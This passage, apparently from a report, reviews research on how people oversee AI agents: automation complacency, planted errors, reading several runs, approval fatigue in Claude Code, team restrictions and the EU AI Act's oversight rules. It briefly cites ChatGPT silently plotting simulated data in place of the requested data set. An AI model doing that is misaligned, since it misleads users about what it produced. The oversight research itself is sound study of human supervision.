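| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Alternating | 14 and 9 by turns | 2 and 7 by turns |

Half of the people with constant automation had the high reliability level and half had the low one, so on average they had as many misses to catch as the people with alternating automation. The two groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly in the first block, but the alternating group did better in all later blocks. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Within the constant group, detection rates didn't differ significantly between people with high and low reliability, which suggests that they became complacent because the automation was steady, not because it was highly reliable. But these subgroups were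 so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The alternating automation caught 72% of malfunctions on average. If people caught 80% of the rest, the two together caught about 94%. To match that, a person working with the steady automation, which caught 87.5%, would have had to catch 55% of its misses. Automation that is worse on average can therefore produce a better team, but only when the steady alternative is fairly poor, since a steady system that caught 95% on its own would outperform the alternating automation and its human supervisor together.

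That comparison leaves out what happens when a good system suddenly stops working. Parasuraman and colleagues switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant group began to catch more malfunctions but never caught as many as the alternating group. Complacency could therefore be harmful even with 99% reliable automation, if that automation later fails completely.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, tested whether people had missed the failures because the gauges sat at the edge of the screen. They moved the gauges to the center and recruited 12 people, none of them pilots. Six used automation with a constant reliability of 87.5%, and six used automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Again, only the group with constant automation monitored it poorly. This experiment is weaker than the earlier one because the alternating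 automation also failed more often, which gave people more practice at catching failures.

### Why people stop looking

The researchers had predicted the result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view becomes fixed if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes should keep the view from becoming fixed.

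The effect also depends on other work competing for the person's attention. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied, though they did so well that there may have been little room for a difference to appear. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow faulty advice or fail to act because the system gave no warning, and finds that training and instructions don't prevent it.

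In the 1992 report, people with constant automation were no better at steering or managing fuel than people with alternating automation, though they should have been if they had shifted attention from the automated system to those tasks. Singh and colleagues found no such improvement either. Perhaps the extra attention made too little difference to measure, or perhaps people stopped looking at the gauges without using the time for anything else.

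Watching a good system less can also be a sensible choice. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who corrects an AI's output. If the AI errs with probability $p$, and a worker who makes effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$, the final output is right with probability

$$1-p\,(1-q(e))$$

Effort therefore adds at most $p$ to the accuracy, and $p$ shrinks as the AI improves. The paper proves that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting any effort from the worker grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Suppose a check always catches an error and takes effort that the refund reviewer values at £3. If the agent errs on 4% of requests, checking is worthwhile for the reviewer only if a right outcome pays at least £75 more than a wrong one. If the agent errs on 0.4%, the difference must be at least £750.

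### A steady error rate is not steady behavior

In the cockpit experiments, constant reliability meant a constant error rate. Malfunctions came at unpredictable times, and the green light did not show when the automation had missed one. Agent B has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it is constant in this sense, although nobody can predict how any one run will end. These results therefore give no reason to think that run-to-run variance keeps a reviewer alert. They suggest that the reviewer of an erratic agent could become as complacent as the reviewer of a deterministic one.

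Changes in reliability from one period to the next helped. At the refund desk, the nearest equivalent would be an agent that has a bad week followed by a good one, perhaps because of an update or a change in the mix of requests. This could happen whether or not the agent varies much between runs of the same request.

The experiments also measured only whether people caught failures, not whether they could predict them. A glance at four gauges shows whether a pointer has moved, so someone who keeps glancing will catch most failures without being able to predict any. The refund reviewer can't check a proposal at a glance, so even an alert reviewer needs to know the error boundary to choose which proposals to open. The workers who met errors among Marvin's safe objects had plenty of reason to be alert, but only about half of them made the best choice.

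### When an explanation makes people less careful

A better understanding of a system may also lower people's guard. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested how to continue. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, while the others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produces its suggestions. The researchers had the assistant put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

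The better-informed group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of its letters, and Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, flagged more errors in the finished letters. Rismani and colleagues had expected this group to let fewer mistakes through. They tentatively suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem competent and led people to trust it too much. The longer video also mentioned that the system filters suggestions before showing them, which may have led viewers to think the bad ones had already been removed.

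The evidence for this effect is weak. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with mistakes in 11% of the suggestions that the better-informed people accepted and 22% of those that the others accepted. In the main study, the share of accepted suggestions with mistakes was higher in the better-informed group, but not significantly. That group also had fewer native English speakers (42%, against 67%), which could explain some of the bad grammar. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on the faulty suggestions people accepted, but 48 people are too few to rule one out.

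Even if the effect is real, it is an effect of knowing how suggestions are generated, and the video didn't explain which ones were likely to be wrong. A reviewer who learns only that the refund agent runs on a language model with a filter doesn't know where to look for errors, as they would if they learned that it misjudges late deliveries.

### How people review code from an agent

Programmers can miss an agent's errors even when they check its work quite actively. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a defect that the checks didn't detect in the last two. The instructions warned people that the checks covered only basic functions.

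People fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but they often tested the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it.

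The order of the tasks allows a small test of complacency. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people careful and that one success made them less careful again. But people fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their alertness had merely worn off, they should have returned to about that rate, not fallen to 9%. The 11 cases come from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others (people fixed 8% of the defects in one and 75% in another), so chance and difficulty probably account for part of the drop.

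Labeling code as AI-generated seems to make people look at it longer without changing how they read it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners who reviewed four files. Human programmers had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as AI-generated. People looked longer at labeled passages, up to 15 seconds or 60% longer for a complex passage of 25 lines. Their eyes' jumps between points were no shorter, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly, although many said they had.

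The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of those faults people found, so the extra seconds may have helped. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference must be the time it took to make the repair.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

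An organization that worries about complacency can plant errors of its own instead of making its agent less steady. Many airports do something similar with software that inserts stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of baggage, a practice called threat image projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common and gives screeners frequent feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide.

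Rarity itself makes people miss targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there. They also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so planting threats probably leads screeners to stop more harmless bags. The case that planting threats helps screeners detect real ones is partly indirect, since it relies on this research and on evidence that feedback improves motivation and performance.

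The coding experiment provides more direct evidence, because the researchers planted all the defects. After the first three tasks, they showed people how well their solutions had worked. In the next three tasks, people fixed silent defects nearly twice as often.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which people... | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| went beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
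| tested a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. One participant, who had felt sure about all three tasks but failed one, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly after that. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

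Reviewers can miss errors even when errors are frequent. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who verified the output of an AI system for judging teaching videos. About a quarter of their ratings concerned planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

Such figures are useful because an employer can count the planted errors a reviewer misses, but usually not the real ones. Suppose the shop mixes eight wrong proposals a day in with the refund agent's 200 and blocks any payment that would result. After 20 working days it has 160 planted errors, enough to estimate the reviewer's catch rate to within about eight percentage points. If the rate is 44% and the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, more than half of the agent's own errors get through. The shop could also pay the reviewer for each planted error caught, so that the reward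 for effort no longer shrinks as the agent improves.

Planted errors could distort a reviewer's mental model, though. If the shop scatters them over requests the agent always gets right, the reviewer may start to distrust the agent there, for the same reason that Marvin's scattered errors confused the workers. Telling the reviewer afterwards which errors were planted would let them discount those when judging the agent. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who learns to spot a £600 refund for a £60 jacket may still approve a refund based on a plausible misreading of the policy.

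## Experiments that show reviewers several answers at once

Rerunning an agent can help a reviewer find some of its errors, but only if the reviewer correctly interprets the differences between runs. Researchers have tested what people conclude when they see several answers side by side. Most of these tests used short answers and predictions, and a few used full agent runs.

### One, two or three passages

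In September 2023, when asked which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, ChatGPT sometimes said the United Kingdom, which is right, and sometimes Germany. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) built an experiment around this question. They took a passage with each answer, edited the two to have the same structure, and paraphrased them to get three correct and three incorrect passages. The 252 participants each read one, two or three passages, and the experiment covered every possible mix of right and wrong. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's capacity.

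People who read conflicting passages thought less of the AI. "You can't trust it to give you a real answer," one wrote. Average comprehension scores were about the same whether the passages agreed or conflicted. After adjusting for the share of correct passages and other factors, Lee and colleagues found that conflict raised comprehension. In separate analyses, conflict helped people who read two passages but had no significant effect on those who read three. But passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong, so the share of correct passages determines whether they conflict. No regression can cleanly separate the two, so the benefit is plausible but not established.

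The participants had also answered the question before reading anything, so the researchers could see who changed their minds. The table combines the researchers' counts for people who read two or three passages and whose first answer differed from the answer in most of those passages.

| First answer | Passages | Switched to the passages' majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All wrong | 15 of 16 (94%) |
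| Right | Two of three wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Wrong | All right | 25 of 26 (96%) |
| Wrong | Two of three right | 27 of 38 (71%) |

One dissenting passage made people 25 percentage points less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. The groups were small, but the results suggest that disagreement made people more cautious about the AI without helping them tell which answer was right.

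Three passages may have worked less well than two because people could choose the answer that appeared most often. One participant felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages". With two conflicting passages there is no majority, so the reader has to think about the content. A third passage also gives people more to read.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model's accuracy is above about 90%, and two when it is lower. That threshold would be too low for the refund desk, where checking becomes worthwhile at an error rate of 5% and an agent with 90% accuracy errs 10% of the time. The experiment also used a single question, hand-edited passages and a model from 2023, and participants had no chance to learn from repeated use.

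### Unanimous and divided panels

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used many more cases. In its main experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. They made each prediction alone, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then decided again. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases.

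Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, average accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. When the five split three to two, people's accuracy didn't improve significantly after they saw the advice.

The next table shows what people did when they disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

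| Task | Kept a right answer: panel unanimous | Kept a right answer: panel split | Switched to the right answer: panel unanimous | Switched to the right answer: panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

As with the Nobel passages, agreement made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Relying more on unanimous panels is a good policy if they are usually right, as they were here. But the advisers on these panels were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of tests, and each was trained on a different random sample of the data. Agreement between runs of one language model is weaker evidence because the runs share all their training.

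Experts also respond to agreement between AIs. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams that each had two AI teammates. The humans agreed on an answer, saw the AIs' answers, and then gave a final one. When they revised an answer, the most common reason was that the AIs agreed (55% of decisions). Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Disagreement between the AIs could also do harm. When one AI was right but the other repeated the team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

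The teams did get better at picking the right answer when their AIs disagreed, going from 27% to 75% over the tournament. They could learn which AI to trust because the AIs were different systems with different strengths. A reviewer who compares runs of the same agent can't learn this, since the first run is no more reliable than the second.

### What people think variation means

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed each of 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a display of one answer from GPT-4, a display of ten answers to the same question, and a version of the ten-answer display with similar passages highlighted. Questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the model seemed showed no statistically significant differences between the displays. With 19 people spread over four questions, the study could have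 detected only large differences.

In interviews, people drew different conclusions from what they saw. Several took agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability, and one said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another, who had seen conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But one person who had asked who invented the lightbulb thought the varied answers showed that the model was very knowledgeable.

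A fourth person said that after seeing the differing answers to the puzzle, they had no idea what the model would do next time. They had correctly learned that the model is erratic on puzzles like this one, although their comment seems to support the view that variation prevents people from forming a mental model. If they had seen only one answer, they would have predicted the model's behavior less accurately while feeling more confident.

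The puzzle also shows the danger of counting answers. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest child in her family, while Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The one with an elder brother must be Clarissa, yet eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira. A person who went with the majority would have been wrong, but might have noticed the mistake by reading the explanations. Several of them start from the claim that Keira has an elder brother and then add that her brother must be younger.

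### When every answer shares the same error

If agreement between answers reassures people, it will also reassure them about errors that appear in every answer. The cleanest test of this is *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers had queried the model three times about each car, once with only the photos, once with only the specifications, and once with both. Half of the participants saw only the verdict from the third query, and the other half saw all three.

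The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave no information about whether the AI was right.

| Partial verdicts | What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Overall verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | All three verdicts | 80.0% | 25.0% |
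| Disagreed | Overall verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed | All three verdicts | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the verdicts agree made people a third less likely to catch the AI's errors, while seeing them disagree had almost no effect. Accuracy on the cars where the verdicts agreed still rose by 3.8 points, because participants followed the AI more often and it was better at the task than they were. That gain does little to help a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

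People had reason to treat agreement as evidence, since outside the experiment it usually is. They also got no feedback, so they couldn't learn that agreement was uninformative here. The result for wrong advice rests on only eight cars where the verdicts agreed. But the partial verdicts were at least based on different information about the car. Repeated runs of an agent normally start from the same information, so there is even less reason to consider them independent.

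Oddly, disagreement had no effect on these people, although it made others more cautious. This may be because they always had an overall verdict to rely on, whereas the readers of two conflicting Nobel passages had to choose for themselves. If so, putting one recommended answer above the dissenting runs may remove much of the benefit of showing those runs. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, which would at least avoid the false reassurance.

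Suppose the agent at the refund desk handles 200 requests a day. It always gets 172 right, always gets 12 wrong, and decides the other 16 as if by flipping a coin, so it makes 20 errors a day on average. The reviewer now sees five runs of every request and checks only the requests where the runs differ. Checking these requests, about 15 a day, prevents 7.5 errors, or one for every two checks. Random checks would find one error in ten. But the reviewer misses all 12 requests that the agent always gets wrong, because the five runs agree.

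The other 12.5 errors occur on requests where all five proposals are identical. The runs agree on about 185 requests, and the agent is wrong on 6.8% of those, compared with 10% of all requests. More runs wouldn't help much, because even a hundred in agreement would leave a 6.5% chance of error. That is still above 5%, so the reviewer should check those requests too. Stopping after the 15 disputed requests costs £45 in checks and £750 in errors, while checking all 200 costs £600. A reviewer who takes agreement as proof is therefore worse off than one who checks everything, even if the extra runs are free. Real agents do make errors of this kind, such as the coding agents that submitted the same wrong fix five times.

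### Marking the claims that differ

Comparing long answers by eye is hard. Before building a tool for it, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (*RELIC*, 2024) watched five people try to check facts by generating several answers. One said that comparing more than three was too much, and that if given ten, they would pick three at random.

The RELIC tool compares the samples for the reader. It breaks the main answer into claims and, for each claim, uses a language model to judge whether each of the other samples supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The reader can click on a detail, such as a birthplace, to see the alternatives in the other samples and the sentences they came from.

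Ten people used RELIC to check a generated biography of Don Featherstone. On average, they rated its ease of use 5.7 out of 7 and their confidence while using it 4.6. All of them said they would never ask an ordinary chatbot the same thing several times to compare its answers. The study shows that people will examine differences between answers when a tool makes this easy, but it doesn't show whether doing so improves their judgment, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors they caught.

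The participants disagreed about what to do with claims that most samples neither supported nor contradicted. Some deleted them, while another kept them if they were minor details. Several made doubtful claims vaguer, for example by changing "2007" to "2000s" because all the alternatives fell after 2000. This is a sensible way to keep what the samples have in common, but it helps only if the common part is true. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model can be consistently wrong, for instance because its information is out of date. The refund reviewer can't make the answer vaguer, since the shop either pays the customer or doesn't.

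A contradiction within a single answer is another warning sign, and finding one takes no extra runs. Mishra and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. Such contradictions may be easier to use than disagreement between runs, because the reader can see that the reasoning fails. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in that experiment contained a contradiction, so this sign could have exposed at most a quarter of the errors.

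### Comparing whole runs of an agent

Comparing several whole runs of an agent takes much more work than comparing answers. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps developers do it. A language model proposes milestones that the runs should have in common, such as finding a share price or an exchange rate, and the developer can edit the list. The tool then shows which runs reached each milestone and what the agents did to get there.

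In the main example, a developer compared five attempts by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others, to rebalance an investment portfolio. None finished the job. Some kept searching websites until a test designed to block bots stopped them. Others got further by writing a script to fetch the prices. The developer concluded that the system should recognize when it is stuck and change its approach sooner. The variation was useful because the better runs had solved the problem that stopped the others.

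Five other experts tried the tool on the same example, in sessions of about 70 minutes. They said it made comparing runs much easier, and one recalled spending hours going through logs line by line without it. Yan and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure the time saved or the errors found. The experts also knew that the runs had failed and only had to find out why, whereas a reviewer must first work out whether anything is wrong.

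*AgentGUI* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long such reading takes. Eight people looked up key information in the logs of agents doing research tasks, one log at a time. They took 90 seconds per question with a new interface and 145 seconds with an existing one. With 14 or 15 questions per log, each log took about 22 minutes with the new interface and 35 with the existing one. At the faster rate, reviewing five runs separately would take nearly two hours. Using that time to test the result of one run thoroughly might well expose more errors, including those that all five runs share.

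## What users report, how they supervise, and what rules ask

Most people at work see one run of a task and decide whether to accept it, because few have time to compare several. Surveys and interviews record what they think of the AI they use, and usage logs record what they approve and when they step in. This evidence comes from people doing their own work, but none of it compares consistent agents with erratic ones under controlled conditions.

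### Complaints about inconsistency

Some software developers complain that the output of AI tools varies from run to run. For *What Needs Attention?* (2025), Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues surveyed developers at GitHub and Microsoft in early 2024 and analyzed 238 complete responses. The developers rated statements about AI tools on a five-point scale. The researchers then used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships between questionnaire answers at once, to find which ratings were associated with trust.

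| What developers rated | Association with trust |
|---|---|
| Quality of the system and its output | 0.60 |
| Keeping to the developer's goals | 0.24 |
| Practical and educational value | 0.14 |
| Ease of use | 0.02 (not significant) |

The 0.60 means that developers who rated quality one standard deviation higher tended to report 0.60 standard deviations more trust, with the other factors held constant. The quality score combines five ratings, including presentation, security and fit with the developer's style, so the 0.60 isn't an estimate for consistency. Only one of the five ratings concerns "consistent accuracy and appropriateness", and a developer could give a tool a low rating on it for being wrong every time.

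Choudhuri and colleagues also compared how much each item mattered for trust with how well developers thought the tools did on it. Keeping to the developer's goals most needed improvement, and consistent accuracy came second. In written comments, developers called the models "capricious" and reported that identical prompts often gave very different answers in different sessions. One developer wrote that "the next day it will give me different results", and so used AI more for repetitive tasks and less for finished code.

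This developer trusts the tool less but doesn't seem confused about it. Knowing that it is erratic, they have restricted it to work where that does less harm. The variation has cost them some of the tool's usefulness, but their trust may be better calibrated than that of a colleague who has never noticed. (They also couldn't know whether the results changed because of sampling, an update to the model, or a difference in the surrounding code.)

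Unreliability was the most common worry in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users from 159 countries. Claude also sorted their answers and found concern about unreliability in 26.7% of interviews, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). One interview could count toward several concerns, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average.

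The unreliability category covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations, and having to check so much that using AI defeats its purpose. The definition doesn't include getting different answers to the same question. A complaint about an AI that invented the same citation every time would still count, so the 26.7% doesn't measure how many people want more consistency.

In a separate count, 37% of people said unreliability was an obstacle to good decisions, and about four in five of them had experienced it themselves. One researcher was misled by answers that were "internally consistent, confident, and wrong", so in that case consistency was part of the problem. Another person complained of a permanent "fact-check tax", because an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong forces the user to suspect everything. Similarly, a reviewer who doesn't know the error boundary has to check every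 proposal.

Bansal and colleagues give a fuller account of how inconsistency might confuse people, though without data on users. They expect users of an inconsistent agent to become unsure whether it has done what they asked, whether it could do it again, whether it would use the same method, and how to steer it. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was supposed to plot a public data set of leaf measurements, but it drew the chart from simulated data. If an agent does this only sometimes, a user who checks one chart and finds real data learns little about whether the next chart will also use real data.

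Run-to-run variance also makes steering hard. A user who rewords a request and gets a better chart would need several runs of each wording to find out whether the new wording helped or the second run was luckier. One of the developers in the GitHub and Microsoft survey already found it hard to improve prompts because they couldn't tell which part had affected the output, and variance makes this worse.

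An agent can also seem inconsistent when it has information the user doesn't. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that buys a surprisingly expensive part because the cheaper one wouldn't fit. A sentence of explanation might clear up the user's confusion, but making the agent deterministic would not.

### Approval and interruption in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file, though users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user.

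| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It takes the increase in interruptions as a sign that these users are still watching.

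Part of that increase may not reflect closer watching, because a user who auto-approves actions has to interrupt to stop a bad one, while a user who approves each action can refuse it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed new users toward approving each step. It also warns that the same shift may be slower in other fields because software is unusually easy to test.

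Users often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who lost confidence in the agent presumably used it less or stopped using it. The share of auto-approved sessions could therefore rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

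People who approve actions one at a time may hardly look at them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine, so the approval rate does not prove carelessness.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. In each session, the research firm running the study replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". It resembles the complacency that psychologists found in the cockpit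 experiments.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which is now the default on most of its plans for individuals and teams.

Users are much more critical of Claude's plans, and reject 39% of them. Perhaps plans are easier to judge than commands, or people pay more attention when the agent asks less often. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show how well they detect errors.

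### What usage logs cannot distinguish

Users might auto-approve more because they have learned where the agent is reliable, because they have become complacent, or because they now give it easier work. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 5% of sessions, and two users whose approval logs look the same each auto-approve 40% of their sessions. One knows the agent's weak spots and auto-approves sessions with a 1% rate of harm, which leaves a rate of 7.7% in the sessions they supervise. The other chooses at random, so the rate is 5% in both the supervised and auto-approved sessions.

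Distinguishing them would require judging what the agent did in each session and comparing supervised sessions with unsupervised ones. Interruptions would need the same check, because interrupting 9% of turns is good only if those are the turns where the agent was going wrong.

Choosing easier tasks is harder to separate from having a good mental model. The developer who kept AI to repetitive work chose easier tasks because of what they had learned about it. If a user's work just happened to become easier, approvals would rise without the user having learned anything. Records from other companies' software that runs on Claude offer little support for the idea that people trust AI mainly with easy work. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical on long tasks,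 and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

In Anthropic's internal data, staff interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because Claude needed less help. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the averages don't show whether staff intervened in the sessions that needed it.

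None of these figures relates supervision to how much the agent varies between runs. They do show that many people let an agent work unattended, even though its fixes can differ considerably from run to run, as Claude's did in Mehta's tests. People evidently don't need an agent to be consistent before they rely on it, although it might be wiser to require consistency.

### How organizations limit their agents

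Companies that deploy agents often limit the agent's freedom so that they don't have to depend on the reviewer's mental model. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people working on 86 agents in pilot or full use. Of those who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five.

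In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works on its own within each task but can't change the sequence. If the refund agent worked like this, a reviewer could always find the order record in the same place in the log.

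The teams said they limited steps because the problem is complex, long runs take time, and an agent's planning is not deterministic. Shorter runs have fewer chances to diverge. If two runs have a 2% chance of diverging at each step, they have an 82% chance of still matching after 10 steps and a 36% chance after 50.

Other restrictions make errors less harmful but no easier to predict. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's systems, writes bug reports and proposes fixes, which engineers then carry out. Three teams run agents in a sandbox, a copy of the real system where mistakes do no damage.

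People also check much of the output. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human judgment. Some of the interviewed teams have a second AI model score its confidence in each response. Experts then review the low-confidence responses, along with a random sample of the high-confidence ones to estimate how often those are wrong.

Some teams also have trouble with consistency over time. They tune their prompts and tests to one model's behavior, and a newer model can break them even if it is more capable. One team therefore keeps old models running alongside new ones. This lets reviewers keep using what they have learned about the old model, but it doesn't reduce variation between that model's runs.

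Pan and colleagues call reliability, which they define as consistent correct behavior over time, the biggest challenge in developing agents. They base this on a survey in which 38% of 29 respondents ranked "core technical performance" first, a broader category that also includes speed and the ability to handle more users.

The study shows that teams restrict their agents, but it didn't measure whether the restrictions help reviewers catch errors. The researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks, and all the data are from 2025. Anthropic now promotes newer models for large tasks that run for hours, so a limit of ten steps may already be less common.

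### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't qualify, but an agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might. The rules on human oversight and consistent performance don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028.

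Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight. According to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, the people who oversee a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, also lists the ability to disregard, override or reverse an output.

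None of these provisions requires identical outputs from identical inputs. They come closer to requiring predictability, because a person can recognize unexpected performance only if they know what to expect. The provider of an erratic system could partly meet this duty by telling reviewers which cases it handles erratically.

The provisions also don't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that requiring this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The low catch rate among its paid testers lends some support to this argument.

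*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act's clause on automation bias as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. Awareness of the bias alone may not achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On the most natural reading, the quality of a system's work must hold steady, even if individual outputs vary. A system that judged 96% of credit applications correctly every month could comply even if another run would have approved some of the applicants it rejected. A deterministic system could fail to comply if its accuracy fell as the mix of applicants changed.

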